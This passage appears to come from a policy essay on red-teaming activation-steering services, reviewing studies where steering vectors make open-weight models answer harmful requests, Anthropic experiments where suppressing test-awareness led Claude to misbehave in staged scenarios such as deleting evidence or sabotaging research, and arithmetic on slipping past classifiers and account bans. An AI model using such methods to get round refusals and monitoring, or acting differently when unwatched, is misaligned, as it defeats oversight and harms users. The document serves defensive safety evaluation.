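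This test simulates a realistic attack on an open-weight model, because outsiders can make the same vectors on their own copies. It is stricter than necessary for a closed model, whose activations outsiders can't read, so the operator might add a second test with vectors that an outsider could build through the API alone.

That second test would be too easy to pass if it used only single random vectors. Korznikov and colleagues averaged 20 random vectors that had each made the model comply with the same request, then tested the average on the other 99 requests. In the study's first version, this raised compliance on Falcon3 7B from 5.7% to 63.4%. On Llama 3 70B, compliance reached 50.4%, about double the rate for random vectors, but on Qwen2.5 32B the averaged vector reduced compliance. The revision lowered the study's other headline figures, so these may also be too high.

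If a fraction p of random vectors makes the model comply with the first request, finding 20 that work takes about 20/p attempts. That is 100 attempts at 20% and 500 at 4%, which matches the range in the paper. At Neuronpedia's documented limit of 240 steering requests an hour, 500 attempts would take just over two hours.

### Why testers need access to the model's internals

An outside auditor with only customer access has to find a service's weaknesses by trial and error. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box audits are insufficient partly for this reason. With access to weights, activations and gradients, auditors can mount stronger attacks and investigate why a model fails. Documents about training, deployment and earlier tests, which they call "outside-the-box" access, help auditors decide where to look. For a steering service, the useful documents would include the list of removed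 features and the tests used to set the limit on steering strength.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an audit and points out that replies obtained this way reflect how the system behaves in practice. A researcher who steers a bare copy of the model bypasses the host's filters and the software that applies the vector, so an attack that succeeds on the copy may fail on the service. Auditors can use internal access to find a promising attack, then a customer account to check whether it works on the service.

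Internal access also matters because a better prompt may exist than those tested, so the success rate of known prompts is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, propose attacks that change a model's activations or weights as a stricter test before deployment. They report that such attacks easily undo even defences designed to resist tampering.

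A tampering attack on a text-only service is a stress test that goes beyond what customers can do. Customers of a steering service pay partly for the ability to change activations, so its operator can't dismiss a failure under such an attack as unrealistic.

### An audit of eight open-weight models

The research institute SRI has tried this kind of audit on a larger set of models. In *Breaking Bad*, Agarwal, Kaur and colleagues (2025) steered eight open-weight models towards answering harmful requests, using two methods to make the vectors. Universal steering trains a predictor on labelled examples and steers every layer. Representation engineering applies principal component analysis to the differences between contrasting prompts and steers only the layers that matter most.

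The researchers used a program to choose the steering strength. It first found a strength at which the model still mostly refused and a higher one at which most replies were gibberish. It then tried values in between and kept the one that produced the largest number of harmful answers to ten requests. The final test used 100 other requests, and the table gives the share that each model answered.

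| Model | Universal steering | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, compressed to 4 bits | 91% | 83% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 94% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2% | 59% |
| Qwen3 32B | 57% | 82% |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 1% | 67% |
| Phi-4 14B | 55% | 0% |

Seven of the eight models answered more than half of the requests under at least one method. A tester using only universal steering would have judged Qwen3 0.6B and Phi-4 3.8B safe, and one using only representation engineering would have judged Phi-4 14B safe. These differences are a good reason to require more than one kind of vector in any test. The abstract describes the smaller Qwen and Phi models as mostly less vulnerable, but under representation engineering the smaller Phi model was far more vulnerable than the larger one.

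OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B resisted both methods. As the steering strength increased, the model went from refusing to producing gibberish, and no strength in between was effective. This is encouraging, but it shows only that two kinds of vector failed. The audit did not test removing the refusal direction or steering with arbitrary features, and the smaller gpt-oss model complied with 94% of requests when steered.

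The rates are less certain than the contrasts between methods. The researchers used Grok-4, a model from xAI, both to generate the harmful requests and to judge the replies. They also tried GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges, but both refused. In one published example from the smallest Qwen model, Grok-4 counted a reply as harmful even though the instructions in the reply were too vague to use. The researchers also did not report a rate for each unsteered model, so readers cannot tell how much of the failure steering caused.

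### Steering in developers' own evaluations

At least one developer of closed models steers them before release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments testing whether Claude behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested. The testers chose 14 vectors that seemed to represent this recognition, ten of them SAE features and four made from contrasting prompts, and steered the model in the opposite direction.

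The evaluation used 100 staged scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence. Claude misbehaved in none of them without steering, and usually remarked that it might be in a test. With steering, the rate was at most 8–9%, and 5% or lower for most vectors. Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without any steering.

Mishra and colleagues cite this result as an 8% rate of misalignment under one steering vector. The figure is real, but it comes from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their reference list gives the earlier card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It measures bad actions in staged scenarios, so it is not comparable with the share of harmful requests that a jailbroken model answers.

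Anthropic also steered with ten random SAE features of the same size and saw no bad actions. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests on Llama, by contrast, arbitrary features often broke refusal. Claude may be more robust, but the two studies measured different behavior, ten features are a small sample, and Anthropic had picked strengths that left the text coherent.

On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised the rate of bad actions from zero to a few percent, while in scenarios about financial crime it stayed at zero. In longer simulated conversations, some vectors increased Claude's willingness to go along with harmful instructions far more than random features did. Those conversations required weaker steering because Claude's replies degraded more easily. An operator should therefore test long conversations as well as single requests.

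Anthropic apparently continued the practice with a later model. *Section 4b*, a set of online notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes experiments with vectors for emotions and personality traits. Vectors for feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model more likely to take destructive actions, while vectors for frustration or perfectionism made it less likely to. Someone reviewing a menu of steering features would probably keep "peaceful" because it sounds harmless. If customers can connect a steered model to tools that delete files or send messages, the red team needs to test its actions as well as its text.

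These experiments investigated the models rather than a steering product, but they show that a developer can fit steering into its normal release process. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic recommends making white-box audits a standard part of pre-release safety evaluations for the most advanced models.

### What each safeguard can stop

Testing also shows an operator which safeguards it needs. Most of those in the table have little direct evidence from steered models.

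| Safeguard | What it could stop | What it would miss | Evidence from steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing features by label | Customers turning up openly harmful topics | Harmless-looking features that weaken refusal | Negative: Korznikov and colleagues found such a feature on Ember's moderated menu |
| Cap on strength | Pushes far beyond a feature's normal range | Vectors that work at ordinary strengths | Indirect: compliance depends on strength, but no study of a cap as a defence is known |
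| Output classifier | Harmful text, whatever caused it | Harmful text that looks like fiction or follows a disclaimer | Five harmful answers came through Ember, which had announced filters; no measured rate is known |
| Conditional steering set by the operator | Harmful requests that a detector recognises | Requests that fool the detector | Goodfire reported better resistance to StrongREJECT, using rules that customers controlled |
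| Adversarial training on activations | Disturbances like those used in training | Other vectors that suppress refusal | Negative: one such model stopped refusing 91% of requests when Mishra and colleagues steered it |
| Vetted access | Anonymous attackers | Accidents, and misuse by approved customers | No measured effect known |
| Rate limits | Long searches through the API | Short searches, and vectors found elsewhere | Arithmetic only |

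A cap on steering strength has to be set for each model. The most effective settings in the SRI audit differed between models by a factor of more than 160 for universal steering and 400 for representation engineering. Differences in the size of the models' activations probably explain part of this. But Korznikov and colleagues scaled their strengths to activation size and still found that Falcon3 7B complied most at one of the lower strengths they tried, while Llama 3 8B complied most at the highest.

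An operator could set the cap by adapting the SRI search to find the highest strength at which the model produces harmful answers no more often than it does unsteered, rather than the strength at which it produces them most often. If the features have no useful effect at that strength, a cap alone can't make the menu safe.

An output classifier's value depends on how many harmful answers it misses. If a steered model answers 40% of harmful requests and the classifier misses 10% of those answers, 4% of attempts succeed. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 87%. The operator should measure the miss rate on replies from the steered model, since steering can change their language or format and make them harder to recognise.

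Conditional steering may work better if the detector runs on the unsteered model, since Xiong and colleagues found that steering can make harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart. A simple version would generate the first few words of an unsteered reply and withhold the steered reply if those words are a refusal. Neuronpedia already generates both replies for every steering request, so this check would add little computation there. Prompts that jailbreak the unsteered model would still get through, and there seems to be no published test of this design.

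If the vector is fixed, the operator can also correct the vector itself by removing a learned harmful direction, as Li and Kasneci did. Learning a separate direction for every feature on a large menu would be slow. The directions they learned for three traits overlapped, with cosine similarities from 0.24 to 0.84, so one shared correction might be partly effective. When they used an average direction to correct a sycophancy vector, the increase in attack success fell from 10.6 to 4.7 percentage points, which still left the steered model less safe than the unsteered one.

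Vetted access and rate limits do more when the host combines them with a classifier. If the classifier catches 90% of harmful answers, an attacker sets off about nine alerts for every answer that gets through. Suppose that the host closes an account at the third alert. The chance that at least one harmful answer gets through before then is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

An attacker with throwaway accounts can start again each time one is closed, and five accounts would raise the chance to about 79%. A host that checks who its customers are can stop the attacker from opening another account after the first is closed.
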